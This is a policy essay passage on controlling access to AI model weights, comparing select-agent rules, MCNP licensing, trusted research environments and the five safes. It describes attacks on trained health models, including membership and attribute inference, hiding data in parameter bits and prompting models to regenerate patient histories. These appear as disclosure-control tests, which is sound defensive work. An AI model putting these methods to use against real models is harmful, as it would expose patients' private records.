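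Old stocks are a known gap in the registration system. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) describes at least 100 cases since 2003 of select agents found at facilities not registered for them. Often a scientist had left and nobody had taken over the samples, or the label used an outdated name. In the best-known case, in 2014, workers found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus. In September 2026 CDC proposed a dedicated form for such discoveries and a clearer duty to report them at once, with comments open until 9 November. Forgotten copies of a weights file would be much harder to find, because people don't come across them by chance when they clear out a lab.

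In the main recent change to the rules, the two departments removed five agents from the list, effective 16 January 2025. APHIS (2024) names them as three species of *Brucella* (bacteria that infect livestock and people), African horse sickness virus, and a pathogen of maize and sugar cane. Laboratories had registered the *Brucella* species with CDC more often than any other agents, so the change should relieve many laboratories. Other proposals from January 2024 would clarify the duties of responsible officials and add a requirement on restricted experiments (Federal Register, 2024). CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) left these for a separate rule.

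### What the rules leave out

The select-agent rules cover organisms, toxins and some genetic material. A laboratory needs a licence for a virus's genetic material if that material can produce infectious virus by itself, and for genes that can make a working version of a listed toxin. It needs no licence for a genetic sequence written out as letters or for papers about how the pathogen works. Anyone can download the sequences of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus, and American free-speech law would make it hard to withdraw them.

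This omission matters more as biologists get better at building viruses from sequences. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. A government can still intervene when somebody turns a sequence into physical material. In a June 2026 letter, AI executives and others asked Congress to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and keep records of them. Emergent BioSolutions (2026), which sells an anthrax vaccine and so has a commercial interest in the subject, quotes the letter's warning that AI may erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

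Model weights do not fall neatly on either side of this line. They are information, like a genetic sequence, but using them takes a computer instead of a virology laboratory. The closest equivalent to a DNA synthesis company would be a firm that rents out the chips needed to run the model. A government could ask such firms to check their customers. That might work for the largest models, but it would do little about models that can run on a desktop computer.

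A list of named agents also goes out of date. The select-agent list includes hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses but not the Covid-19 virus itself, which had already spread worldwide. Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* describes a 2026 federal policy on high-risk biological research, under which officials will judge a project by its possible consequences rather than by whether it involves a listed pathogen. But the policy works through federal research grants, so it may not cover laboratories without federal funding.

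For AI, a list of named models would go out of date almost immediately. The two departments took nearly a year to turn their January 2024 proposal to remove agents into a rule. A regulator working at that speed might still be restricting a model after open-weight models had caught up with it. Licensing models by capability would be better, provided the requirement ended once open-weight models had the same capabilities.

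### MCNP, a program that needs a licence

The US government already restricts some computer files to approved people. One is MCNP (Monte Carlo N-Particle), a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory that simulates how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. It follows many particles one at a time and chooses the outcome of each collision at random, according to measured probabilities. Engineers use it to design reactors and radiation shields, and medical physicists use it to plan doses. Because the same physics applies to nuclear weapons, US export rules limit who may have the program.

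A centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory distributes the program. Applicants must state who they are, where they work, their citizenship and why they want the program. Licences go to individuals, not universities, so a student needs her own even if her supervisor has one. Users may not pass on copies. Under the export rules, giving such software to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as exporting it to her country.

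MCNP is a better precedent for weights than a virus in one way, because it is a file that somebody can copy in seconds. A government can vet individuals for a digital object like this and still have thousands of scientists use it. The licensing is much lighter than for select agents, since nobody inspects a user's office to see where the program is stored. MCNP's long use is evidence that vetting is workable, but there is little public evidence about how many unlicensed copies exist, so it is unclear whether vetting keeps the file contained.

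Competing programs also limit what the licence can achieve. OpenMC, begun by a group at MIT in 2011, and Geant4, maintained by an international collaboration with CERN, do much of the same work, and anyone may download them. The government therefore controls one well-tested program, but not the ability to simulate neutrons. This may be acceptable for MCNP, because a weapon also needs uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. But some misuse of an AI model, such as breaking into computers, needs no scarce material.

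The United States came close to adopting similar rules for model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of the most capable closed models, with exceptions for some allied countries. The rule did not cover open-weight models. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule, so how it would have worked in practice is unknown.

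### What RAND found in other industries

The select-agent rules are not among the cases that Mitch and colleagues examined, but their findings help to explain why those rules have worked fairly well. They conclude that a security regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way of checking compliance and real consequences for failure. They found examples of regimes that fell short on each of the first three:

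- American electricity companies ran a voluntary scheme to keep the grid reliable, and some did not follow it fully. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005.
- The government's scheme for approving cloud services could not keep up with applications, and some agencies used unapproved services while they waited.
- The office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60, while complaints and breaches rose substantially.
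- Some of the scanning tools that companies used to prove that they protected payment cards missed known weaknesses, so insecure companies received certificates.
- The government went more than a decade without updating its computer-security guidance for chemical plants. Its authority to enforce the whole scheme expired in 2023.

The select-agent programme has avoided the worst of these problems partly because it is small. It carried out 196 inspections in a year among 230 registered organisations, a ratio the health-privacy office could not approach. The number of organisations has also fallen since 2015, which makes the inspectors' job easier but may partly reflect the cost of compliance. When the government announced the rules, *Sweeping controls on select agents* (Brickley) reported official estimates that more than 1,500 institutions would each pay between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement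 them in the first year.

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to improve security at AI developers, and rate each of them:

| Option | Who would take part | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
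| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are informed judgements. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which existing regimes produce the best security, and few of the people they interviewed worked at AI companies. They do not recommend a single option, because they think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers expect the models to be.

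Government-enforced standards are the option closest to the select-agent rules. Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers would register their most capable models, and the institute would assign each model to a tier, perhaps by the amount of computation used to train it. The developer would then submit a security plan for approval and accept inspections. Government specialists would try to break into the developer's systems, and the institute could fine the developer or suspend its operations.

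This would protect the weights while they stayed with the developer, but it would not by itself let anyone else study them. The plan is aimed at developers, and a university that received a copy would be a holder but not a developer. The select-agent rules apply the same standard to both ends of a shipment, in this case the laboratory that sent the plague and the vaccine group's university. A licensing scheme designed for sharing weights would need to do the same. Few universities could meet the standard alone, so a government that wanted independent checks on the most dangerous models would probably have to pay for a few secure sites where outside researchers could work.

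## Keeping the data in place: trusted research environments and the five safes

A few secure sites can serve many universities if researchers come to the material instead of receiving it. Custodians of health and statistical records increasingly work this way, running trusted research environments (TREs), secure computing systems where approved researchers analyse data they cannot take away. The National Health Service (NHS) in England calls them "secure data environments".

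The main argument for a TRE is that a researcher who never receives a copy of the data cannot lose it, sell it or forget to delete it. When a dbGaP project closes, NIH relies on the university's assurance that the files are gone, whereas the custodian of a TRE can close the researcher's account. The custodian can also record what each user does.

Researchers also get more detailed data in a trusted research environment. A custodian that hands out copies usually removes detail in case a copy leaks, for example by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands. Inside the environment, it can leave in nearly everything except names and other direct identifiers, so a researcher can study a rare disease in a small town.

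The same arrangement could work for model weights. An outside team could fine-tune a model on the custodian's machines, read its internal states, and keep the measurements but not the weights. Only the custodian would need the level of security that RAND proposes. But the team would depend on the custodian, which could watch its experiments, limit its computing time or delete the model before anyone had rerun the tests.

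A TRE also works only if its software stops users from taking records out, and UK Biobank (2026) reported that some users of its platform had exported participants' data. Photographing the screen is harder to prevent. A photograph might expose a few patients, but nobody could steal a large model's weights that way.

### How the five safes began and spread

Most British TREs follow the Five Safes framework, which began at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency. Green and Ritchie (2023) recount in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* that ONS staff asked their board at the start of 2003 to let academics analyse confidential records in a "virtual research data centre". Ritchie helped develop the framework at ONS, so he knows its history well but is not a neutral judge of it.

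The act that governed ONS's business data dated from 1947, when Parliament had not imagined anyone using the data except to produce totals, so ONS had to negotiate at length to establish that researchers' access was lawful. The proposal to the board divided protecting the data into four parts: projects, people, settings and outputs.

By 2008 ONS had added a fifth part, the data themselves, so that the framework could describe everything ONS released, including files that anyone may download. ONS cannot control who uses those files or where, so all the protection has to come from what it removes beforehand, which the four-part version did not cover. A researcher in New Zealand suggested the name "five safes" in the early 2010s.

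The custodian now considers five questions:

- **Safe projects:** Is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe people:** Can the users be trusted to handle the data properly, and do they have the skills?
- **Safe settings:** How well does the place where they work protect the data?
- **Safe data:** Is there enough detail for the project, and no more than it needs?
- **Safe outputs:** Could the results reveal something about a person?

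Parliament gradually changed the law to match. A 2007 act created the status of "approved researcher", and the Digital Economy Act 2017 set up separate accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs. Statistics agencies in Canada, Mexico, Norway and elsewhere adopted the framework. Australia wrote a version of it into a 2022 law on sharing federal data.

Health researchers adopted this approach later, because health custodians had usually sent out extracts of their records. In *Trusted Research* (2020), Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national institute, described a "decisive pivot" from releasing data to letting researchers analyse them remotely under the five safes. HDR UK expected the change to answer public concerns about the use of health records. In its *TRE Green Paper*, however, it said access to existing research cohorts would not necessarily change. UK Biobank, one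 of those cohorts, let researchers download data until 2024.

### Loosening one control and tightening another

A custodian does not need strong controls under all five headings, as Green and Ritchie show with three versions of the same dataset. ONS or a similar body could put a fully anonymised version on the internet with no conditions. It could offer a second version as a download under licence. It would then have some confidence in the users, but they might still make mistakes, so it would remove most geographical detail. The third version could keep almost everything except direct identifiers, because trained researchers would use it for an approved project in an isolated system, and staff would check each result before release.

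Ritchie has suggested setting the data's level of detail last, once the custodian knows who needs the data, for what purpose and where they will work. Others think the project should be assessed first, because good security cannot justify a study that should not be done.

The controls also affect each other. One group of statisticians worried that researchers who sent analyses to a remote system could work out individual records from the results, and proposed limiting the results. Ritchie replied that the problem was the researchers, so controlling them better might be more effective. The same disagreement would come up with AI models, where a developer could either restrict the questions that outside teams may put to a model, which would hamper every team, or put more effort into choosing the teams.

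A developer could also offer several versions of a model, publishing one with dangerous biology filtered out and keeping the full one in a TRE. But statisticians have decades of experience removing detail from tables, while filtering a model is much newer, so developers would have to be more cautious about relaxing the other controls.

### One project, from application to published table

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know how many people with Huntington's disease, a rare inherited brain disorder, receive treatment for depression in one part of Scotland. She applies to the TRE at the University of Dundee, which works on behalf of bodies such as NHS health boards.

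Reviewers first consider whether the project could benefit patients and the public. If an outside company is involved, it may have to sign a contract. As the University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for TREs* explains, the epidemiologist must also complete training and sign a declaration before she can log in. Some custodians require more. According to the UK Data Service's *UKDS SecureLab*, a guide to a similar service for mainly social and economic data, the data's owners must approve the application, and staff check the device in each researcher's office.

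Dundee's staff then select only the data the project needs and pseudonymise it by replacing each patient's name and health-service number with a code. Each patient has the same code in every record, so the epidemiologist can link a hospital diagnosis to a prescription without learning whose they are.

Pseudonymised records can still identify people. According to Mondaq's *ICO Consults On Draft Guidance On Anonymisation And Pseudonymisation For Research* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says that using a TRE can reduce the risk of identification but does not make the data anonymous. The consultation is open until 19 October 2026.

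The epidemiologist works on a remote desktop. In a typical TRE she can see the records and run statistical software, but she has no internet connection and cannot copy text to her own computer. If she needs a software package that the TRE lacks, she has to request it. Files enter and leave through a technical gate called an airlock. Genomics England's *Research Network Access Agreement (Academic)* (2024) binds users to an airlock policy that covers incoming as well as outgoing files, because software from outside could carry malicious code.

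The system also logs what she does. HDR UK requires TREs to review these logs for inappropriate use and to have their security independently audited. The logs protect people only if someone is required to act on them. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that technical safeguards must be tied to an institution that is accountable for what researchers do after approval.

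After some weeks the epidemiologist has a table, and she asks to take it out. The figures here are invented.

| Age | Treated for depression | Not treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 to 59 | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| 60 and over | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| All ages | 27 | 39 | 66 |

A member of staff checks every file before it leaves, and rejects this one. The table contains no names, but someone in the area who knows a young man with Huntington's disease could learn from the first row that he has also been treated for depression.

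Deleting the "1" would not help, because a reader could recover it by subtracting 14 and 12 from the total of 27. The simplest solution is to merge the two younger groups into "under 60", with 15 people treated and 17 not. The checker also needs to know what has already been published. If an earlier paper gave the figures for people aged 40 to 59, a reader could subtract them from the merged row and find the young man again.

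Custodians check results in two ways, which HyLode's guide *Safe health data* calls rules-based and principles-based. Under the rules-based approach, staff release a table if it meets fixed criteria, such as a minimum count in each cell, often five or ten. Under the principles-based approach, the minimum is only a rule of thumb, and the checker considers what the numbers describe.

Fixed rules are quick and consistent, but they can give the wrong answer. A table showing that all 30 residents of a named care home have dementia would pass a minimum count of ten, yet it reveals every resident's diagnosis. A count of one would fail the same rule but might be harmless if it refers to a hospital with a scanner. Judging these cases takes staff who understand statistics, and researchers may have to wait for them.

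Staff checking work on AI models would look for different things, such as instructions for making a weapon that a researcher had extracted from a model. A limit on file size would be more useful than it is for health data, where a damaging fact about a patient fits on one line. The weights of a large model run to hundreds of gigabytes, while most tables and graphs are a tiny fraction of that size. Staff could probably release small adapters more readily than a contract should allow, since adapters are useless without the weights. Whole models trained inside a TRE are harder to release, and Dundee requires a report on simulated attacks before one can leave.

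### Four designs

TREs differ mainly in how close researchers get to the records. The US Census Bureau runs research data centres jointly with other federal agencies at more than 30 sites, mostly universities. Researchers traditionally had to travel to one of these centres and use a terminal connected to the Bureau's computers, although the Bureau has begun to let some projects work remotely. Researchers swear to keep the data confidential for life, and breaking that oath can mean up to five years in prison.

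A project that uses the Bureau's own confidential data must also benefit the Bureau's work. This test is much narrower than Dundee's, and an AI developer that copied it could more easily deny its critics access.

Swansea University's Secure Anonymised Information Linkage (SAIL) Databank lets researchers work from their own desks. According to Understanding Patient Data's *What are Secure Data Environments?*, it holds health and administrative records for the population of Wales, some going back about 30 years. SAIL is distinctive in dividing the task of protecting identities. An organisation that supplies data sends the medical details to Swansea and the names and addresses to an NHS body, which turns them into codes, so Swansea's staff never receive the names.

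NIH set up the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) in 2020 to pool health records from hospitals across the United States. It kept three versions of the data in a single enclave. One had artificial records that imitated the real ones, and another had real records with the dates shifted and the postcodes shortened. The most detailed version had true dates and full postcodes, and researchers needed ethics approval to use it. N3C varied the data and who could use it while keeping the setting the same.

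Researchers using OpenSAFELY never browse individual records. A team led from the University of Oxford built it during the Covid-19 pandemic to study family doctors' records in England, which stay with the companies that already store them for the doctors. Researchers write their programs using dummy data and send them to run on the real records. They see only summary results, which staff check before release. In its first large study, the team examined the records of 17 million adults to find out who was most likely to die of Covid-19.

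OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of every program run on the real data. Patients can see what researchers have done with their records, and other scientists can see whether a team ran 20 analyses and reported only one. But researchers can't look through the records themselves, so they find oddities, such as a recorded age of 200, only if they think to write a test for them.

For model weights, the OpenSAFELY design may be the most useful of the four, since most research on a model is done by running programs. It resembles the National Deep Inference Fabric, which already runs researchers' experiments on public models. A public log would help others reproduce the work, but it would also let the developer see what its critics were testing, so the custodian might delay publishing the log entries until a study was finished.

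All four systems protect privacy, but Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose using TREs to prevent misuse. They sort biological data into five levels. Most data would stay open, but the top levels would include data on which mutations make a virus spread more easily among people. They worry that somebody could use these data to train an AI model to design more dangerous pathogens. In earlier work, some of them found that further training on human viruses made a genetic model better at predicting which Covid-19 variants would evade immunity.

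Bloomfield and colleagues take much of their design from health TREs, including isolated machines, tight control over software and a check on everything that leaves. They caution that health TREs have not hosted large-scale AI training, which might require special computing clusters or help from the big cloud companies. A TRE for the largest models might need the same resources.

The risk of misuse also makes the choice of people more important. A researcher who remembers one patient's diagnosis can do limited harm with it, but a dangerous method may be short enough to memorise, and no airlock check can detect what a user remembers. Keeping the weights in place would stop a malicious researcher from passing on the model, but not from using it to learn something dangerous.

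### What the UK now expects for genomic data

In April 2026, after sellers offered UK Biobank data on Chinese shopping sites, a minister promised Parliament new guidance on the control of research data (UK government, 2026). The Department of Health and Social Care published the resulting guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), on 2 July. It sets out how the Department expects government-funded holders of human genomic data to decide on requests, how researchers should access the data, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad.

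The Health Research Authority, which coordinates the approval of health research, summarises what is expected of major data holders in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). They should provide access through secure data environments, control international access and base their protective security on the five safes. A holder that still sends out copies would probably have to change its practice or explain why it has not.

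Scrutiny of applications from abroad makes a researcher's location part of the judgement about safe people. Our Future Health, a large British health study, already reviews the country where researchers are based as well as the researchers and their organisations, according to its *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers' data safe*. Location is a cruder test than training or a good record, but a custodian may have little chance of enforcing its rules in a country whose courts would not help.

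The guidance is not a new law, and it is not addressed to companies that hold genetic data without government funding. For cyber and personnel security, the Department refers holders to requirements that already apply. The guidance's effect will depend on whether funders and regulators check that holders follow those requirements.

### The missing pass mark

Critics complain that the five safes describe good practice without setting a minimum standard, so a custodian can consider all five questions, answer them badly and still claim to have used the framework. Green and Ritchie accept this. They concede that a custodian would be using the five safes even if it skipped ethical review, handed the data to people it trusted and saw no need to remove detail. They also mention a British government organisation that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a claim they consider meaningless.

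After the UK Biobank listings, one of the charity's board members described it as following the five safes. medConfidential (2026), which campaigns on the privacy of health records, publicly disputed this and suggested that the board member had been misled. It is hard to settle who was right without an agreed minimum for what counts as following the five safes.

Green and Ritchie argue against giving each safe a score and requiring a minimum total, mainly because a well-trained researcher and a well-designed computer system can't be compared in a common unit. The controls also depend on each other, since good software may catch an untrained user's mistakes, and a careless user can defeat good software. Statisticians' programs can calculate the risk of identifying somebody in a dataset to many decimal places, but the result depends on guesses about what an attacker knows and wants. No program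 can predict whether an approved user will decide to sell the data.

These are good arguments against a total score, but they don't rule out minimum requirements. Some researchers have proposed "red lines", for example that a custodian may release data without restriction only after fully anonymising them. The Digital Economy Act takes a similar approach by requiring accreditation, which the UK Statistics Authority oversees. A TRE that fails accreditation cannot be used for research under the act, even if its owners think they have balanced the five safes well.

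Someone still has to decide what the minimum should contain. SATRE's *Computing technology and Information Security*, part of a British specification for TREs, marks each requirement as mandatory or recommended. It requires a TRE to give users clear guidance on its software tools, but only recommends automatic security updates for that software, where possible. An AI developer might want to reverse those priorities, because a thief who exploits one unpatched program could take the whole model.

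A minimum standard also needs an outside body to enforce it. NHS England requires its secure data environments to follow the five safes, but accreditation had not started when the UK government set out its policy for them, and the government considered the existing checks sufficient in the meantime. A developer that opened its own TRE to outside researchers would be in an even weaker position, because it would be judging its own security. Its claim to follow the five safes would mean little until an independent body could inspect the system and refuse to approve it.

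## How health-data environments already treat trained models

Researchers often train models inside trusted research environments and then want to use them elsewhere, so custodians of health data already have to decide whether the weights may leave. A hospital might want a model that spots patients likely to deteriorate, and a team abroad might want to test the same model on its own patients. Custodians hesitate because the weights might reveal something about the people in the training data.

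More of these models appear every year. *TWICE* (2026), which presents a model of intensive-care patients, mentions several others that predict what will happen to a patient next. Delphi-2M was trained on the records of 400,000 UK Biobank participants, and CoMET on those of 118 million patients across 310 health systems.

### Why staff cannot check a model by reading it

A trained checker can read all of the few dozen numbers in a table. A regression, such as a formula relating blood pressure to age and weight, is even easier to check. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, explain that staff can usually release a regression with little checking because each coefficient summarises everybody in the data.

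Ritchie and colleagues think a trained model shouldn't be assumed safe to export just because a regression is. A model may have millions of parameters, stored in a file that people can't read. Some types also store training records. A support vector machine, for example, sorts patients into two groups by drawing a boundary between them, and it keeps the records closest to the boundary in order to classify new patients. A researcher who exports the model also exports those records, perhaps without realising it. Other models don't store records, but they have so many parameters that they can fit an unusual patient closely enough for her to be identified from the model.

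A dishonest researcher could also hide data in a model. He could overwrite the last few digits of each parameter, which would barely change the model's predictions. One byte in each of 10 million parameters would hold 10 megabytes, or 200 characters on each of 50,000 patients. Ritchie and colleagues know of no clear way for staff to check for this.

Checkers also have no agreed point at which an image reconstructed from a model is close enough to the original to count as a disclosure. Ritchie and colleagues show an image that researchers reconstructed from a model trained on public images. It does not match the original, but people are good at recognising faces from poor copies, and a doctor might recognise an unusual tumour from an imperfect scan.

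### Testing whether a patient was in the training data

The standard way to measure the risk that a trained model will disclose personal data is to attack the model. GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), the public summary of a British research project, focuses on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

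Suppose an addiction clinic trains a model to predict liver disease from age, weight and routine blood tests. An employer has the results of an employee's health check, including whether her liver is healthy. He enters her details and sees how confident the model is in the right answer. Models tend to be more confident about records from their training data, so unusually high confidence suggests that she has been a patient at the clinic.

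The custodian can run the same attack before releasing the model if it has kept some of the clinic's records out of the training data. To take an invented example, the attack might label 540 of 1,000 training records and 460 of 1,000 other records as training records. It would then be right 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. But if 19 of the 20 records it most confidently labels as training records really are, those 19 patients are exposed. They are likely to be people with unusual records, which a model has to fit almost individually.

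An attacker who knows that someone is in the data can try to learn more about that person, which GRAIMATTER calls attribute inference. Sometimes the attacker can know that someone is in the data without using the model. GRAIMATTER gives the example of a man who knows that a dataset covers every patient at a Dundee hospital in June 2021, and that his uncle was a patient there that month.

If a model generates medical histories, someone could enter the start of a person's history and ask the model to continue it. The result would be hard to interpret. A prediction of metformin for a patient with type 2 diabetes would reveal little, because doctors prescribe it to most such patients, but a rare diagnosis with the right date would almost certainly come from the patient's record.

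### Three defences

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. The training software caps each record's influence on every update to the weights and adds random noise. The researcher chooses a number, ε (epsilon), and the method guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Practical versions allow a very small chance of exceeding that limit.

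If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and an attacker can learn almost nothing about whether somebody was in the data. If ε is 5, the factor is nearly 150, so the guarantee is weak, although real attacks often learn less than it allows. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate, often especially for patients with rare conditions.

GRAIMATTER's team also wrote "safe wrappers", code that researchers add to their own programs so that training produces safer models. The wrappers take little effort to use, but neither they nor differential privacy can guarantee that a model is safe, so GRAIMATTER advises custodians to run the attacks anyway.

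The third defence is for the custodian to keep the model and let outsiders send it questions. This stops any attack that requires the weights, and the custodian can watch for suspicious behaviour, such as a long series of nearly identical questions. Keeping the model also stops outsiders from studying how it works inside.

### Which models may leave

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which runs a TRE for data from long-running studies of British volunteers, has the simplest rule. Researchers may not take any model out, whatever its type or purpose, because participants' data might be embedded in the weights. They may bring a model in if their application names it, links to the site that hosts it and explains how they will use it.

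UK LLC recognises that researchers have good reasons to want to take their models out of the environment, such as testing them on other data or using them in a clinic. It encourages them to share code with other users inside the environment instead. It last changed this policy in December 2025 and says it will keep reviewing it.

The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) lets researchers export trained models after a review, which *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes. HIC may ask researchers to fill in a triage form at the start of a project, and updates the answers as the work changes. When they ask to export a model, HIC checks that they understand the risks, that the training data contained no more detail than necessary, and that any outside company has signed the required documents. A technical expert then attacks the model with full access to its parameters,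 and the resulting report estimates the risk that somebody could recreate the source data. HIC tries several attacks, bases its decision on the worst case and may refuse the request.

HIC also scans incoming models for malicious code and asks for evidence that their developers trained them only on data that HIC may lawfully host. Such evidence could be difficult to get for a large language model, because developers seldom publish a full account of their training data. HIC treats moving a model between two projects inside the environment as an export followed by an import.

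Dundee's approach is better for science, but it requires scarce expertise. GRAIMATTER found that safe thresholds vary with the dataset and the type of model, and that the tests need expert interpretation, so two custodians could reasonably reach different decisions about the same model. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that a researcher may produce hundreds of regressions and rarely a finished model worth exporting, so custodians have time for a long review.

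The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has no airlock where it could stop or test a model, because approved researchers download its genomic data and train models on their own systems. Its 2025 notice therefore limits generative models to approved users (see the discussion of contracts). This is more flexible than UK LLC's ban, since collaborators at two universities can work on the same model. But it depends on researchers obeying the contract, and NIH does not require anyone to test the model by attacking it.

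Some checks work only if researchers plan for them. If a team trains on every record, for example, the custodian has no unused records to compare with the training data. Ethics committees also need to know where a model will end up. GRAIMATTER gives the example of an emergency department triage tool that one health board commissions and then shares with others.

Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, try to address this with checks that cover a project's whole life. Four of the six researchers had worked on GRAIMATTER. Their framework has six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. It makes 28 recommendations, each assigned to a named role and marked as something that person must, should or could do.

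The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A model trained on data from a few hundred patients of a sexual health clinic and meant for publication would presumably need much more scrutiny than a blood-pressure model for use inside one hospital. Custodians do not have to adopt the framework, but it could make their decisions more consistent.

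### Foresight

Foresight, a model trained on the records of most people in England, ran into a problem that none of these tests would have caught. It predicts medical events much as a phone's autocomplete predicts words. *Foresight* (2022) describes the first version, which drew on doctors' written notes as well as coded records. Five clinicians tested that version with simulated patients. According to King's College London, researchers tried it in two NHS trusts.

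The national version of Foresight was much larger. Researchers from University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. They used de-identified data on about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, or roughly 175 per person. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that they built it on Meta's Llama 2. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided the computing, but NHS England said neither could see the data or the model. The trained model had to stay in the environment with the data.

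Membership inference against Foresight would reveal very little, because nearly everybody in England is in the training data. The greater danger is that somebody with the weights and part of a patient's history could extract the rest. Keeping the model inside the health-data environment was a good way to guard against that.

The project stopped in June 2025 for another reason. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known the project was using family doctors' data, which the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

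The doctors' complaint was about purpose, which is hard to control with a general model. An output checker can compare a table with the question the custodian approved. But Foresight learned from more than 40,000 types of event, so it could answer a huge number of questions, many unrelated to Covid-19. UK LLC warns researchers about this and audits their projects to make sure they keep to the approved scope.

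NHS England and its critics also disagreed about the law. DESIblitz, an online magazine, quoted an NHS England spokesperson as saying that the training data were anonymised, so data protection law would not apply. That is a strong claim about linked records with names and addresses removed. In draft guidance from 2026, the Information Commissioner said that a secure environment does not by itself make data anonymous. medConfidential (2025) complained to the Commissioner about the project, arguing that HDR UK, the national institute that helped the researchers get access, was legally responsible for the data.

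NHS England marked Foresight as paused on its website, and the notice was still there in 2026, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. Some of the researchers published a preprint about the project in August 2026. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential says the preprint contains no results from the secure environment because the team had not asked staff to check any before the pause. It asks what evidence supported the team's earlier public claims of success. medConfidential firmly opposes the project, but the question is fair.

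According to medConfidential, a 2026 government direction has since allowed wider use of the family doctors' data collected for Covid-19. A similar project might therefore avoid the objection that stopped Foresight, though patients may still feel misled.

medConfidential would rather that models never left at all. Researchers would test them inside, and only new medical knowledge would come out, such as the finding that a drug helps a particular group of patients. Staff can check a finding like that, and other doctors can challenge it. This would work well for many studies, but less well for a tool like the emergency-department triage model, since a hospital needs the model itself or a way of sending it questions.

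Researchers elsewhere can also reuse a model's design without its weights. *TWICE* mentions a team that adapted Delphi-2M's architecture and trained it on data from 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, an American health system. Retraining can show whether the method works on other patients, but it cannot confirm the original model's results.

### UK Biobank's warning about weights

In June 2026 the committee that investigated the sale listings for UK Biobank data also saw a "reasonable prospect" that somebody could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce those data, and it called for a faster review. The committee gave no test results to support this, and said that, as far as UK Biobank knew, nobody had ever identified a participant without that person's cooperation. The committee's warning is a reason to run attacks on these models, but it does not show that any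 of them leaks data.

The committee also proposed that UK Biobank and other custodians commission research on re-identification, covering newer AI models and defences such as differential privacy. Any new rules will come too late for some models. Researchers who downloaded data before the 2024 change could train models on their own machines. The platform that replaced most downloads let users take out results without a check until it closed in April 2026, so they could have taken out weights too.

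Models also complicate a participant's right to withdraw. UK Biobank can delete her record from its dataset, but a model already trained on that record will still reflect it unless researchers retrain the model without her data.

The law may treat some weights files as personal data. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reported on its scrutiny of ten large AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, a law firm's summary, says data protection law may cover a model if someone could use it to single out a person, link records about them or extract their data. The ICO would judge each model separately, taking its safeguards into account. The report covers commercial developers, but a hospital's model could presumably meet the same test. Anyone with a copy would then need a lawful reason to hold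 it, even if they had never seen the original records.

### Dangerous models with no private records

These rules are meant to protect the people in the training data, not to protect the public from what a model can do. If a laboratory trained a model entirely on published virology papers, Dundee's attacks would expose no patients. Differential privacy would limit what the model kept from any single paper, but the model could still learn what many papers have in common, including how to make a virus spread more easily. The NIH notice would not apply, because the laboratory used no controlled data. UK LLC would keep the model inside its environment, but only because it does this with every model.

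Dundee's procedure may be more useful than its tests to a custodian worried about misuse. The custodian could also give experts full access to attack a model, judge it by the worst result, and refuse to release it on that basis. The experts would try to get dangerous help from the model, including after fine-tuning, instead of trying to recover patients' records.

They would have a harder job, though. In a privacy test, the custodian has the training records and can check whether the attack recovered them. Nobody has a complete list of the harmful things a model could help with, so a misuse test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the weights are safe to share.

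## The case that weights are information and no precedent fits

If experts do get dangerous help from a model, its developer still has to decide who else may have the weights. Contracts, licences and secure environments all offer a middle course between publishing the weights and keeping them private, but some people doubt that a middle course exists for weights. They argue that weights are information, which anyone can easily copy and pass on, and that the rules for viruses and patient records depend on features that weights lack.

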